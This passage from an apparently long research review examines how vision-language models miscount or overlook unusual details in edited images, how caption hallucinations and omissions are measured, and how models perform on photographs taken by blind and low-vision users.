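| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

If anything, the average overstates the models' accuracy. The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, and about half of the illusions were unaltered, so a model could score 50% by guessing. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%. Accuracy was 1.01% for birds with an added leg and 2.50% for four-legged animals with an added leg. The size of the altered feature may matter a little, since bird legs are thin, and the models did much worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), which fill more of the picture.

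Repeating the questions did not help much. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, and each model's most frequent answer to a question made up 93% of its answers on average. The two models' stated confidence was 91%. Models also made errors when they did not have to produce a number. All five models answered yes when asked whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs", and across all subjects they correctly rejected such statements only 25% of the time.

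*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, finds a smaller but still large effect. It uses 554 pairs of original and edited pictures, covering 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part, such as ears, wheels and tails. Many of the edits are obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds and chose a count from four options. The majority was right about 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the edited pictures, although a majority of 25 is more reliable than one person. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the edited pictures. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. Their accuracy on the edited pictures was similar, at 46.8%, when they completed a sentence instead of choosing from four options.

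Models missed absent parts more often than extra ones. When an edit removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, they gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when an edit added something. Under the Bayesian account, this may be because a dog with three visible legs could be an ordinary dog with one leg hidden behind another, while a fifth leg is hard to reconcile with an ordinary dog.

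Results also varied by subject. Models gave the usual number for 73% of edited insects and other bugs but only 9% of edited buildings, perhaps because buildings vary much more in how many of each part they have.

### What strengthens or weakens the expectation

If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, making the subject easier to recognise should cause more errors. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture, and average accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, to 12.6%. Naming the subject in the question seems to matter less. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change, presumably because the models had already recognised the subject in the picture.

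Removing the background had a much larger effect. It raised average accuracy on VLMBias from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. However, the edits changed more than the background. For the animals, Vo and colleagues cropped the picture to the legs, which removed the head and body as well as the lawn. They also redrew flags and boards to look less like the originals. The edits therefore made the subject harder to recognise and left fewer other things in the picture.

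CounterCount describes a more careful version of this experiment. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and in place and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by only 4.3 percentage points. This may underestimate the effect of recognition, since a leg or a feather may be enough to identify a bird, but the 21 points from cropping and redrawing probably overestimate it.

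Asking models to be careful improves their accuracy only slightly. When Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible, accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points. Asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7 points. In CounterCount, a warning that some images were digitally altered and that counts might be unrealistic raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning made no difference to people's accuracy.

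Letting models reason before they answer also helps only modestly. It raised the average accuracy of four open models on CounterCount's edited pictures by 3.8 percentage points. On VLMBias, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% and then fell. Vo and colleagues call the fall "overthinking", but the experiment did not set the length of the reasoning, and the hardest pictures may have led to the longest reasoning. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge pictures did so for only 30% of questions. It answered about half of those questions correctly, compared with 25% of all questions.

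### Odd scenes and control questions

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ContraSense, a test that contradicts expectations about more than the number of objects. Its images are whole generated scenes, such as a black banana, a cat larger than the surrounding buildings or a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions, an image generator made pictures from them, and five people removed the pictures that did not match. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions on topics such as the objects' colour, number and positions, and the oddest thing in the scene. Several members of the team also worked on OODBench.

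The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60% on these scenes and 86% on a set of ordinary ones. The weakest, DeepSeek-VL-7B, scored 36% and 81%. People scored 96% on the odd scenes. The scores look worse than they are because of how Lin, Su and colleagues calculate them. A picture's score is the lowest of its six results:

score = min(p₁, p₂, …, p₆)

where p₁ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One mistake in six therefore counts the same as six. If errors were independent, a model that answered 92% of questions correctly would score 0.92⁶, or about 61%, and one that answered 97.5% correctly would score about 86%. GPT-4.1's drop of 26 percentage points could thus correspond to a drop of 5 or 6 points per question.

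The two sets are also less closely matched than an original and its edited copy. They show different scenes, and the ordinary set includes questions about what objects are for, while the odd set includes questions about what is strange. When Lin, Su and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still correctly answered more than 95% of one type of question about the ordinary scenes, but did far worse on the corresponding questions about the odd scenes. This shows how much an ordinary test can overstate a model's use of images, but also that part of the gap between ContraSense's two sets comes from easier questions in the ordinary set.

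VLind-Bench, the test that includes a Statue of Liberty with a sword, accounts for such differences by checking other skills first. Lee and colleagues count a model's answer about the sword only if the model has already passed checks on common knowledge, object recognition and whether it accepts a strange statement given in text. These checks can change how models rank. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B each answered correctly on about 21% of all the altered scenes. On the scenes for which each had passed the checks, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly about 42% of the time and InstructBLIP about 15%. Many of LLaVA-1.5's failures therefore had causes other than a language prior.

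GPT-4o was right about 90% of the scenes for which it passed the checks, far better than the slightly newer GPT-4.1 did on VLMBias. The prompts explain some of the difference, because Lee and colleagues told the models to forget real-world common sense and had them judge a statement that named the sword. The edits also differ in how easy they are to see. A sword looks nothing like a torch, but a fifth leg looks just like the other four, so a model can find it only by keeping track of each leg. Even GPT-4o was right about only 61% of scenes that contradicted facts about weight.

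### Whether models extract the detail

The most direct way to find out whether a model has extracted the number of legs is to look for it in the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language model has half a billion parameters. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict the leg count from the model's internal numbers, and tested it on 696 new pictures.

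The probe was right 95% of the time on the image encoder's output, 91% after the connecting layer, and 89% at the last layer of the language model, just before the answer. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

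The probe might have detected traces of editing rather than the extra leg. An image generator made pictures of four-legged animals and then edited some of them to add a leg, so only the five-legged pictures had been edited. Running the four-legged pictures through the editor without changing the legs would test for this.

Vo and colleagues also tried the probe on drawings of four or five plain rectangles, which contain no such traces. The probe was right 98–100% of the time at every stage, while the model's own answers were right only 66% of the time. This is good evidence that the model fails to use information it extracts. But drawings have no usual number of rectangles, so a strong expectation cannot be the only reason for the failure.

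Another approach is to examine attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the picture contributes to the next word. In CounterCount, the edited parts got 35% more attention per patch when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B. The extra attention may not have caused the correct answers, since a more conspicuous extra ear could attract more attention and also be easier to count. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore increased the attention themselves. A model computes a score for each patch and turns the scores into weights with softmax, the formula that classifiers use for probabilities. Adding log α to a patch's score multiplies its weight by α before softmax rescales all the weights to add up to one. If the patches that show the ears have 10% of the total weight, tripling them raises their share to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

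Across 14 open models, this change raised accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It gives the model no new information about the picture, so some of the evidence must already have been in the model. The gain is small, and it is an upper bound because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best, which would produce some improvement by chance alone.

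Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and hid the image patches that identify the subject. Their method finds an approximate word for the numbers that represent each patch inside the model. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some patches correspond to "peacock" and others to "leg". Blocking the "peacock" patches while the model answered raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on leg counting from 41% to 59%, on a mixture of ordinary and edited animals. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 14 percentage points. Blocking the same number of random patches helped less. Blocking patches gives the model no new information about the legs, so recognizing the peacock was evidently biasing the count. The evidence for three legs may still have been weak, because even weak evidence may decide the answer once the expectation of two legs is gone.

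Adding solved examples to the prompt also restored many correct answers. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points on edited pictures and by 3 on ordinary ones. Where possible, each answer appeared equally often in the examples, so the model could not improve just by copying the most common one. The counting results are still ambiguous, because accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 percentage points. The examples may have made the model more likely to give unusual numbers for any picture. The colour results are clearer, because the same model gained 19 percentage points on animals in the wrong colour and also gained 2 on animals in their normal colour.

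Vo and colleagues tested whether examples helped models count the legs of VLMBias's animals, with mixed results. They showed each model one four-legged and one five-legged animal, labeled with the correct counts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its replies sometimes disputed the labels. When the researchers also said that they had verified the labels and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 61%. However, three-quarters of the animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could have done well by using the hint and guessing five.

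With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number of legs for only 13% of the animals, down from 97%. But it gave the correct number for only 8%, so nearly four-fifths of its answers were wrong in some other way. If o4-mini could count the legs and had only been defaulting to the usual number, the hint should have produced far more correct answers. An inability to count these legs seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for o4-mini.

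Some models do much better because they locate each leg before counting. Moondream-2B, which has two billion parameters, has a counting mode that marks a point for each object and counts the points. It counted the legs correctly on 74% of VLMBias's animals. Molmo-72B, which can choose whether to point, was correct on 90% of the animals when it pointed and 49% overall. These results show that the pictures contain enough information for a fairly small model to count the legs. They do not show that GPT-4.1 has the same ability and fails to use it, because developers trained Moondream and Molmo to point.

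Asking other models to work in this way has helped less consistently. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, asked Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL to outline each star or leg and give its coordinates. This substantially improved their counts of stars on altered flags, but counting legs remained difficult. Vo and colleagues found no significant improvement from telling models to locate things before counting them.

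Training a model to count animals' legs seems to do little for its performance on other subjects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen2.5-VL models that got none of VLMBias's animal images right. After training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals paired with their leg counts, one reached 35% and the other 22%. They improved much less on VLMBias's other subjects. If the models had learned to rely on the picture over their expectations in general, they should have improved more on those subjects too.

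Each account explains only some of these results. The masking and colour results are good evidence that large models extract some details and then give the expected answer anyway. When counting legs, models still give many wrong answers after the expectation is removed, so they often seem to fail to extract the number as well. A single wrong answer can also have both causes, since a model with only weak evidence for a fifth leg is more likely to give the expected number.

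### Artefacts, weak counting and rarity

Flaws in generated pictures that people ignore, such as a leg that joins the body at an impossible angle, are unlikely to explain most of the models' errors. Vo and colleagues drew the flags, boards and grids with ordinary code, and the models did badly on those too. Wang and colleagues used the same image generator for ordinary and edited pictures, and kept a picture only if two people who did not know the intended answer both gave it. Models also made the same kind of error on Mayer and colleagues' rare scans, which are real. People have little trouble with the edited pictures when given enough time. In a study of VLMBias's animals with 78 participants, accuracy ranged from about 45% to 96% depending on the time limit, and people counted the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

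Poor counting is harder to rule out as a cause of the errors on edited images. A perfect score on the originals doesn't show that a model can count, because it can recall that a Go board has 19 lines without counting them. The models failed every question about altered Go and Sudoku boards, and many of them would probably miscount 20 lines on a board they had never seen. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the originals showed no such decline, presumably because the models were recalling the larger numbers.

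Alzahrani and colleagues reply that poor counting should scatter the errors over many numbers, whereas 77% of the errors on edited pictures were exactly the usual number. This shows that expectations shape the errors, but not that the models could have counted correctly, because a model that cannot count would probably also give the usual number. A better reply is that expectations also cause errors where there is nothing to count, as with wrongly coloured animals and the Statue of Liberty's sword. This reply has limits, though. When Wang and colleagues tested models on pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number, solved examples did not reliably help, and for some numbers they made the models worse.

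Five-legged dogs are very rare, so a model that always says "four" will seldom be wrong about real dogs. These experiments therefore cannot show how often a description tool makes mistakes in daily use. But some of the edits resemble real situations. Dogs lose legs in accidents, and models are especially likely to overlook a missing part. A chess player may give a weaker opponent a head start by removing a piece before the game, which is one of the changes that models missed on VLMBias. Someone who cannot see the board might well ask whether a piece is missing.

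### Results for newer models

GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 31% on VLMBias, compared with 20% for the best of the original five models. Most of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it reached 85%. It scored only 5% on animals with an added leg. Grok 4 scored 18% overall and 3% on the animals.

CounterCount includes results for models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, was right about 96.9% of the originals, the highest score of any model, but only 47.5% of the edited pictures. Two open models did better on the edited pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. People, who complete the task in seconds, still score about 33 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-31B. These scores are not directly comparable with those on VLMBias, because many of CounterCount's edits are much more obvious. Newer models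 are still weak at counting legs. Gemma-4-31B scored 41% in Wang and colleagues' test, even though that test included ordinary animals.

The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. On VLMBias, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer 68% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version 53%. On CounterCount, larger models in most of the newer open families gave the usual number less often and were more accurate, but the reverse was true for Gemma-3. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for their main comparison, and the 16 models they tested do not include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may do considerably better with reasoning on, but the gains from reasoning alone have so far been too small to close the gap.

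## Measuring errors in free-form descriptions

Free-form descriptions are harder to score than answers to a question like "How many legs does this dog have?", which has only one right answer, because thousands of different descriptions of a picture can be acceptable. A bad description may be false, such as one that gives a five-legged dog four legs. It may also be true but incomplete, such as "A brown dog stands on a lawn", which omits the extra leg that a sighted person would probably mention first.

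Omissions are harder to score than false statements, because every description leaves out most of what is in the picture and someone has to decide which omissions matter. Researchers separate the two errors by measuring precision, the share of a description's statements that are true, and recall, the share of the important content that the description covers.

### Similarity to human captions

The oldest automatic measures compare a model's caption with captions people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr, one of the most common, splits each caption into sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection. It then computes the cosine similarity between the model's caption and each human caption, and averages the results. METEOR mainly matches individual words, while SPICE matches objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

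A detail that only one person in five mentioned adds little to such an average, however important it is. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a broken fire hydrant whose spray made a rainbow. Two machine captions described a red hydrant on a street and differed only in whether it was "spewing" or "spraying" water, yet their CIDEr scores were 139 and 205. A human caption that also mentioned the damage and the rainbow scored 121. Over 500 photographs, human captions averaged 112 and the best model's captions averaged 142.

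### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed a more direct measure called CHAIR, which counts objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = (invented objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIR_s = (captions with an invented object) / (all captions)

A program searches each caption for the 80 object types labelled in COCO, and for synonyms such as "player" for "person". An object counts as invented if it appears neither in the picture's labels nor in any of the human captions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a chair and a table, and a model writes "A dog sits on a chair beside a table with a laptop on it". One of the four objects is invented, so CHAIR_i is 25%, and CHAIR_s counts the caption as one that contains an invented object. Neither score would change if the dog in the photograph had five legs, and a model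 that wrote only "a dog" would get a perfect score.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that models with better caption scores usually hallucinated less. The main exceptions were models trained directly to increase their CIDEr scores. The table compares five models before and after that training. People sometimes incorrectly cite this work as showing that better-scoring models hallucinate more.

| Model | CIDEr, before → after | Captions with an invented object, before → after |
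|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr scores improved for all five models, but three of them invented objects more often. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. In one case, a caption that placed a non-existent cat on a bed scored 69.7, while a caption that correctly mentioned the bed, a blanket and a pillow scored 52.5. Another model, trained to make its captions hard to distinguish from human ones, invented fewer objects even though its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3.

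CHAIR is still in use, although descriptions have become much longer. If each object a model mentions has an independent 2% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty objects has a 33% chance. CHAIR_s can therefore improve just because a model writes less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked for this in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), when they tested a method for reducing hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, a VLM from 2023. The method also shortened the captions. It produced 16.0 hallucinated tokens (words or parts of words) per 100 tokens, barely fewer than the 16.2 produced with an ordinary way of choosing words.

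### Asking about objects one at a time

POPE, another common test, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of scoring sentences. Half of the questions are about objects that are absent from the image. These objects are chosen at random in one version, are common in the whole collection in another, and often appear alongside the pictured objects in the "adversarial" version.

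In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with ordinary random sampling fell from 83% on the random version of POPE to 78% on the adversarial version. In both versions, it recognised about 73% of the objects that were present, so the fall came from answering "yes" more often about plausible but absent objects. POPE is therefore a useful check on whether a model reports absent objects because they usually appear with the ones in the image.

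POPE's questions name the object, so they cannot measure whether a model would have mentioned it without being asked. A model may confirm that a picture contains a rainbow but never include the rainbow in a description. The questions are also about whole objects, so a fifth leg or a missing shirt would not affect the score.

### Rating precision and recall separately

Kasai and colleagues rated each caption from 1 to 5 for precision and for recall, without knowing who or what had written it. To avoid counting one mistake twice, they mentally corrected any misidentified object before rating recall. If a caption called an otter a dog, they lowered its precision score but did not also lower its recall score for omitting the otter. The two machine captions of the hydrant got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, while the human caption got 5 for both.

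Human captions averaged 4.82 for precision and 4.35 for recall, compared with 4.54 and 3.97 for the best model. These models predate current VLMs, but the ratings reveal errors that the automatic measures still miss. One photograph showed a boy wearing a tie and no shirt. Three of the four models described him as wearing a shirt, and their captions scored 3 for both precision and recall. The fourth model accurately mentioned only the tie and a lamp, so its caption scored 5 for precision but 3 for recall. CHAIR would give all four captions a perfect score because the tie is real and "shirt" is not among its 80 object types.

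Kasai and colleagues observe that the worst machine captions often described relatively rare situations, where the unusual fact was the most important one. However, they chose these examples by hand and did not compare error rates on usual and unusual photographs.

The automatic scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings. CIDEr's correlation was 0.21 for precision and 0.11 for recall. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare the caption with the image itself, had correlations of 0.17 and 0.28. It was better than CIDEr at detecting omissions, but still unreliable for any single caption.

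Combining the two ratings means deciding how much each matters. Kasai and colleagues average them, then subtract points for problems such as poor grammar. But Rohrbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which some visually impaired people preferred correct captions and others preferred more complete ones, so no single weighting will suit everyone.

### Early tests of novelty

Some researchers built tests for things missing from a captioning model's training. For *nocaps*, Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) collected ten reference captions and one comparison caption for each of 15,100 photographs. The photographs show nearly 400 kinds of object that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. Models could learn captioning only from COCO, but they could learn to recognise the new objects from labelled pictures without captions.

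A model trained only on COCO had a CIDEr score of 73.7 on photographs of familiar objects and 30.4 on photographs containing only new ones. It called a rifle a baseball bat and a dolphin's fin a bird. Forcing captions to include the names found by an object detector raised the score on new objects to 66.7, still well below the 91.6 for human captions. It also produced some odd captions, including one that described a man holding "a baseball rifle".

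CIDEr can detect this kind of omission because most people who describe a picture of a dolphin will mention the dolphin. But a reference caption can only reveal an omission if its writer recognised the unusual thing and chose to mention it. In a pilot study, a worker called a red panda a "brown rodent", so Agrawal and colleagues gave the workers a list of the objects in each picture.

Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, tested new combinations of familiar concepts. They chose 24 pairs, such as "black cat", "small plane" and "man eating", and removed pictures with the chosen pairs in their captions from the training data. The model still saw other black things and other cats. It then wrote five captions for each test picture, and the score was

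Recall@5 = (pictures where at least one caption contains the pair) / (all test pictures)

Two leading models averaged 3.0% and 6.5%, though the second reached 33.3% when its training included the pairs. The models usually named the object correctly but left out the adjective or used a different one, for example describing a small plane as a "white and green airplane". These captions could be entirely true, and CHAIR would count no errors in them.

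People often left out the pair too, which may help explain why even the 33.3% score was low. Among pictures with the pair in at least one of their five human captions, an average of only 1.57 captions contained it. When all five did, the fully trained model's score rose to 75.2%.

Nikolaus and colleagues also tested a model that ranked existing captions by how well they matched a picture. Its scores are not comparable with those for written captions, because the scoring method was different, but removing the pairs from training barely lowered them, from 47.0% to 46.3%. The captioning models' failures therefore came largely from how they generated text rather than from an inability to recognise the combinations.

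Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, because VLMs trained on web captions have almost certainly learned about dolphins and black cats.

### Long descriptions and model judges

Current VLMs can describe an image in several paragraphs, and checking each statement by hand is slow. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) report that annotators needed 18 minutes to mark the mistakes and omissions in one description of an artwork. Their automatic method splits the VLM's description and an expert's into objects, attributes and relations. A language model then checks whether each item in the VLM's description appears in the expert's, which gives a score for mistakes. Reversing the comparison gives a score for omissions.

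The US National Gallery of Art wrote the expert descriptions for accessibility. According to the human annotators, GPT-4o made few mistakes but covered only 50.1% of the information in the expert descriptions. The automatic method matched people's rankings of descriptions better than most alternatives but was less reliable at finding the exact errors. It scored 0.68 for locating omissions and 0.58 for locating mistakes, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing.

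The omission score also gives every item equal weight. The expert descriptions contain an average of 161 objects, attributes and relations, so omitting the one strange detail would lower a score by well under 1%, about as much as omitting the colour of a sleeve. Ananthram and colleagues note that users could add weights, but someone would have to decide which details matter.

Comparison with a reference can also penalise a model for being observant. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a judge that splits a caption into separate claims and computes

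precision = supported claims / (supported claims + unsupported claims)

The judge marked a claim about a wooden beam as unsupported because the reference captions did not mention one. A model that correctly reported an unusual detail could lose points in the same way if the reference writers had overlooked it. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Of 14 models, Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest precision by word overlap (0.313) and the highest according to the judge (0.879), partly because its long captions included a preamble about the task.

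A judge that sees the image does not need a reference, but it may make little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that adding the image improved judges' accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. Judges tended to prefer answers that looked informative, even when they could answer the question correctly themselves. This is a particular problem for unusual images, because a judge may prefer a detailed description of what such pictures normally show to a short, correct one.

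In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into good answers and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3.5 model judge them. When the models scored answers one at a time, they gave 24.6–47.6% of the flawed answers the same score as the original, depending on the model and the instructions.

With the simplest instructions, scores changed for 56–68% of flawed answers, but also for 50–57% of answers with harmless edits. Much of the change was therefore unrelated to the errors. Judges did better when comparing two answers side by side, failing to choose the good one only 12–23% of the time. But they also picked a winner in more than three-quarters of the pairs where the difference was harmless.

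Judge models may also make the same errors as the models they score. If both tend to describe dogs as four-legged, the judge may accept a description that gives a three-legged dog four legs. Ananthram and colleagues use human-written references partly because such shared errors could endanger people who rely on the descriptions. Small tests make scores less certain too. Zhao and colleagues' method scored more than twice as high as the next-best method on MMHal-Bench, but had mixed results on CHAIR and other tests. They advise caution about the MMHal-Bench result because the benchmark has only 96 samples and uses one GPT-based judge.

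### Scoring the unusual detail itself

Some newer tests still measure only false statements. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), models mark the hallucinated words in long captions, so they cannot mark a detail that the caption omits. Such tests can favour models that say less. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) finds that most existing remedies for hallucination increase precision but noticeably reduce recall. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) guards against this by counting false claims and missing facts separately on 160 images with human-written captions. It would detect a missing rainbow if the human caption mentioned it, but would count it as only one missing fact among others.

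The closest test to a direct score is *CAVE*, by Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025). It contains 309 real photographs and screenshots with something odd in them, and 52 normal ones. Models describe whatever is anomalous, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer matches one of the 334 anomalies that people identified. The F1 score combines correct answers (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed anomalies (FN):

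F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

GPT-4o scored highest, at about 57%. It was also the judge, which is a weakness, although its judgements agreed with a person's on 90% of the 50 pairs checked. Models did better on anomalies that people found surprising and easy to spot. When told what the anomaly was, every model explained why it was odd more than 80% of the time, so a lack of general knowledge was not the main obstacle.

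But models tested on CAVE are told to look for anomalies, whereas a blind person who asks for a description may have no reason to suspect one. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) also tests models by asking directly for the odd item in a picture, and GPT-4o found it 47.6% of the time. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) scores how well a model's text captures an unusual element, but the model completes a sentence rather than writing a description.

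None of these benchmarks tests whether a model mentions the one unusual detail when asked for an ordinary description, without a hint. A researcher could test this with CounterCount's pairs of original and edited pictures by asking a model to describe each picture and counting how often it mentions the changed part. The test would need the originals because a model that reported a fifth leg on every dog would get a perfect score on the edited pictures alone.

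## Tests on photographs and videos taken by blind people

Most of the pictures in the tests described so far are sharp, upright and well framed, because sighted people took or selected them. A blind person photographing a can of soup cannot see whether the label faces the camera or whether a thumb covers half of it. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared first-person videos taken by blind and sighted people. In the blind people's videos, the subject was often off-centre or out of focus, the camera was often tilted or unsteady, and some views were badly lit or partly blocked.

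BLV people's pictures also differ in what they show. Many are close-ups of packaging, because people want to know which product they are holding. Others show things that few sighted people photograph, such as guide canes, braille displays and liquid level indicators, which warn that a cup is nearly full. A blurred, tilted picture of a soup can is an example of unusual capture, a form of covariate shift. A model trained on web pictures has probably had few examples of braille displays, even though they may be everyday objects to their owners.

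### VizWiz

The best-known source of such photographs is VizWiz, a phone app introduced in 2010. A blind user took a photograph and asked a question aloud, and a sighted worker or volunteer replied. According to *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the research collection from the app has more than 31,000 photographs with their questions. Users took the photographs because they needed an answer, so the collection, unlike ImageNet-A, does not favour pictures that some model got wrong.

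For each photograph, five crowd workers later wrote a caption or marked the picture as unrecognisable, and five noted problems such as blur, bad framing and rotation. Some photographs do not contain the information the user wanted. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packaging were legible.

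VizWiz also has two weaknesses as a test of current tools. Researchers first published the collection in 2018, so its original photographs are at least eight years old, and phone cameras have improved since. The photographs are public, and some developers have trained their models on them.

### What lowered CLIP's accuracy

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on four collections of images. Two came from blind or low-vision people: a set of 8,900 VizWiz photographs, and ORBIT, for which 67 people filmed 486 objects with their phones. The other two, COCO and Open Images, came from the web. CLIP had to choose the right name for each image from a list.

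On average, CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower on images from blind and low-vision people. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a version with the largest image encoder to 22.8 points for a much smaller one. All these versions are now old, and the study is mainly useful for its attempt to separate the effects of content, image quality and wording.

To test the effect of image content, Massiceti and colleagues had CLIP choose from 20 object names. When an ORBIT video showed an object alone, CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects, such as keys, and 41.8% of objects that assist blind and low-vision people. When other items surrounded the object, the figures fell to 50.9% and 25.8%. A likely explanation is that captions in three web collections mentioned the assistive objects about 16 times less often than the ordinary ones. Training on more web data raised CLIP's accuracy on both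 kinds of object but left the gap roughly the same.

For objects shown alone, the gap nearly disappeared when CLIP had five example pictures of each object and matched new pictures to those instead of to names. Accuracy rose to 88.3% for ordinary objects and 86.2% for assistive ones. CLIP's image encoder could therefore already distinguish a braille display from other objects, and much of the problem was a weak link between the picture and its name. In cluttered scenes, however, a gap of about 15 points remained.

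Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each image-quality problem with the others held constant. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz. Obstructions lowered it by 9 points on ORBIT and 14 on VizWiz, rotation by 9 and 8, and blur by 11 and 1. Bad framing appeared to raise accuracy on ORBIT, but only because people began each video with the phone close to the object, which cut off its edges but made it easier to recognise.

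Blind and low-vision people often describe objects by how they feel, but CLIP was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when a label gave an object's material, as in "plastic cup", than when it gave the colour, as in "yellow mug". The web captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

These results do not show how much each of the three factors contributes to the 15-point gap. Wording cannot explain any of it, because the main comparison used object names without colours or materials. Assistive objects cannot explain the gap on VizWiz, because none of the 200 labels for those photographs names one. The four collections also cover different objects, some of which may be harder to tell apart.

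### Product photographs

Garg and colleagues tested vision-language models on a task that blind and low-vision people had told them was important: identifying a packaged product in enough detail to use it. They started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs and kept those that contained text and that at least three of five crowd workers had been able to caption. From these they selected photographs that nearly all the workers considered free of problems, and those in which at least four workers had noted the same kind of problem. They then removed photographs that showed no product, several products, or a product they could not identify with certainty. This left 1,859 photographs, 729 of them clean and 1,130 with quality problems.

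Four models captioned every photograph, and the researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "Lemonhead candy" was wrong for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends. The table shows the share of correct captions.

| Problem in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
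|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Two or more problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Any problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

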